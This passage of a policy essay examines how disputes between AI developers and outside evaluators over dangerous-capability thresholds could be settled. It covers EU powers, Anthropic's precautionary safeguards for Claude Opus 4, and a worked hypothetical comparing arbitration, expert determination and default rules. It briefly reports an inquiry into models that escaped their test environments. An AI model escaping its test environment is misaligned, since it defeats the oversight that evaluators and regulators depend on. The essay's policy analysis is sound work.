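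The European Commission's powers to investigate are stronger than METR's. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) covers model evaluations and fines, but not contests over classification. It lets the Commission demand a model's weights and the same access employees have, and stop the company from logging what the testers do. In urgent cases the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. A company facing a fine gets at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the whole file, including competitors' secrets, provided they don't show those secrets to the company. An American procedure could use the same arrangement when the evidence comes from several developers.

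Europe has barely used any of this yet. In July 2025 the Commission planned to rely on the panel's alerts until its own powers began in August 2026 (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap*). But it did not appoint the panel until June 1, 2026, ten months into that period. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published in late November, does not mention an alert. The panel had suggested questions for the AI Office to ask OpenAI and Anthropic about models that escaped their test environments. On December 6 the Commission was still assessing the answers and could open formal investigations that month or in January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Act exempts research, so the companies may argue that it doesn't cover what happened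 during testing. No company seems to have publicly contested a classification.

### When doubt counts as a yes

A company can also decide before testing what it will do if the results are unclear. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025. Its policy at the time required it to treat a model as over a threshold unless it could show otherwise. In a trial on planning how to acquire biological weapons, people with the model scored about 2.5 times as high as people with only the internet. Anthropic said it had not determined whether the model had crossed its threshold for such weapons, but could no longer rule it out. It therefore applied its stronger safeguards, including filters that block dangerous biological requests and tighter protection of the weights.

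There was no deadlock to resolve, because nobody had to prove that the model was dangerous. The precaution was also fairly easy to take, since Anthropic had the safeguards ready and released the model with them the same day.

Anthropic kept these safeguards on its later Opus models, but it has not treated doubt the same way for every threshold. In its August 2026 risk report, it publicly put itself below the threshold for automated research while privately calling a crossing plausible. Under the 2025 rule, that private statement would have counted as a crossing. A likely reason for the difference is that biology filters inconvenience some users, whereas slowing AI research would affect the whole company.

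OpenAI still acted despite uncertainty that August, when it restricted its Astra model before concluding that the model was Critical. A precautionary rule is likewise meant to put safeguards in place before the danger is confirmed.

### One dispute, five procedures

A hypothetical case shows how the procedures differ. Under a company's policy, a model crosses the biology threshold if novices "with the model" are at least twice as likely to complete a laboratory procedure as novices without it. In the company's trial, 8 of 40 people succeed without the model and 15 of 40 succeed with it, a ratio of 1.88. The company concludes that the model is below the threshold and plans to release it in six weeks.

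The evaluator objects that eight people in the model group hardly used the model, and that only one of them succeeded. Without those eight, 14 of the remaining 32 succeeded, and the ratio rises to 2.19. Only the company has the logs that show who used the model. The two sides also disagree about how long outsiders should test the safeguards if the model has crossed the threshold: the company says two weeks, and the evaluator says eight.

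So they disagree about wording (does "with the model" mean having it or using it?), about facts (who used it?) and about terms (how many weeks?). The trial is also small. By a standard approximation, the chance that the true ratio is above 2 is about 43 percent if everyone is included and 59 percent if the eight people are excluded.

A fact-finder could read the logs and report within a month that the evaluator is right about the eight people, that either reading of the policy is defensible, and that five weeks of testing would be sensible. The company could ignore the report and release the model on schedule.

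A specialist could determine in a week or two who used the model. But the company would still say that "with the model" means having it rather than using it, and the specialist would have no authority to decide what the phrase means.

A regulator with Europe's burden of proof would find for the evaluator, since a company facing a 43 percent chance can't show that its model is below the line. The regulator could also set the testing period. But the release date might pass before the regulator did either, unless it ordered the company to wait.

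Under a default rule with a 20 percent cutoff, the safeguards would apply on the day the results came in. The eight people would no longer affect the outcome, because 43 and 59 percent are both above the cutoff. The rule would not set the length of the outside testing unless its drafters had included a provision for it.

A compulsory arbitrator could decide the whole dispute, and the company would have to obey. But if the arbitrator took the 90 days that New Jersey allows, the award would come about seven weeks after the planned release.

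| Procedure | Speed | Resistance to exaggeration | Secrecy | Who bears the cost of error | What brings the developer in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-finding | About a month | Fair, since extreme claims look bad in print | Hard to keep, because publication is its only force | Mostly the public, if the company rejects a correct finding | Reputation, or a required vote |
| Expert determination | One to three weeks | Good if the fee follows the loss | Easy to keep | Whichever side the mistake hurts | A contract or a law |
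| Regulator | Weeks to many months | Good if it can test the model itself | Easy to keep from rivals | Mostly the developer, if it has the burden of proof | Fines and access to the market |
| Default rule | Immediate | Good, except in close cases near the cutoff | Little to disclose | Mostly the developer | Its own promise or a law |
| Compulsory arbitration | About three months | Poor if the arbitrator averages the two claims | Possible, with a redacted award | Depends on the rule during the case | Legal compulsion |

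The speeds for fact-finding and expert determination are guesses based on how long narrow reviews of AI companies have taken. The default rule looks best for a model that is about to be released, but someone has to write the rule and someone has to check the numbers that go into it.

### Arbitrate the terms and let specialists find the facts

A law could combine these procedures and reserve arbitration for questions where compromise makes sense. The legislature, or an agency acting for it, would set the cutoff and the minimum safeguards.

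Before each major test, the developer and the evaluator would negotiate details such as the number of participants, how much effort to put into drawing out the model's abilities, and who counts as having used the model. If they hadn't agreed after three weeks, an arbitrator would decide before either side knew which answer favored it, and could pick any reasonable figure. The evaluator's plan would apply until the ruling, so the developer would have a reason to take part.

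Once the results were in, the safeguards would start by default unless the developer could show that the chance of a crossing was below the cutoff. Either side could send a disputed measurement to a specialist, who would have three weeks and full access to the evidence. The side that was further off would pay most of the specialist's fee. The regulator would then adopt the specialist's finding or publish its reasons for rejecting it, which should satisfy the courts' demand for an accountable official while making political interference visible. The regulator would also interpret the legal text, subject to review by a judge.

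The arbitrator would return only to settle terms beyond the legal minimum, such as how long outside testing should last or how much of a report to publish.

In the invented case, the parties or the arbitrator would have settled the meaning of "with the model" before the trial, so the safeguards would apply at 43 percent on the day of the results. Outside testing could begin at once if the safeguards were ready. An arbitrator could take two weeks to decide how long the testing should last, and an award of five weeks would still let the company release the model on time if the tests went well.

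Under this design, the default rule largely determines the result, and does so crudely. In a trial of this size, with 8 of 40 people succeeding without the model, the company could clear its model only if 11 or fewer succeeded with it. Eleven successes leave about an 18 percent chance that the true ratio is above 2, and 12 leave about 23 percent. The written threshold is double the success rate without the model, but in practice the threshold is about 1.4 times that rate. If a larger trial gave the same ratio of 1.88, the company would need about 960 people in each group to get below the cutoff. For automated research, it couldn't get that precision at all, since nobody can run the past year of a company's research again without AI.

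Nearly every frontier model might therefore exceed the threshold. Developers would then have little reason to test carefully, since they would already know the result, and would focus on lobbying for a higher threshold. Compulsory arbitration would mostly move the deadlock into the legislature rather than resolve it.

This objection is weaker when the safeguards impose little burden, as with Claude Opus 4, because a company can tolerate biology filters that turn out to be unnecessary. It is much stronger when a crossing means halting a release or a training run. A 20 percent cutoff for a halt would probably be dropped after its first expensive false alarm. The legislature could set a higher cutoff for more burdensome measures, say 20 percent for filters and monitoring and 50 percent for a halt. But at 50 percent, the eight people who hardly used the model would matter again, because the chance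 is either 43 percent or 59 percent depending on whether they are counted. The company and the evaluator would again argue about them unless they had settled the counting rule in advance.
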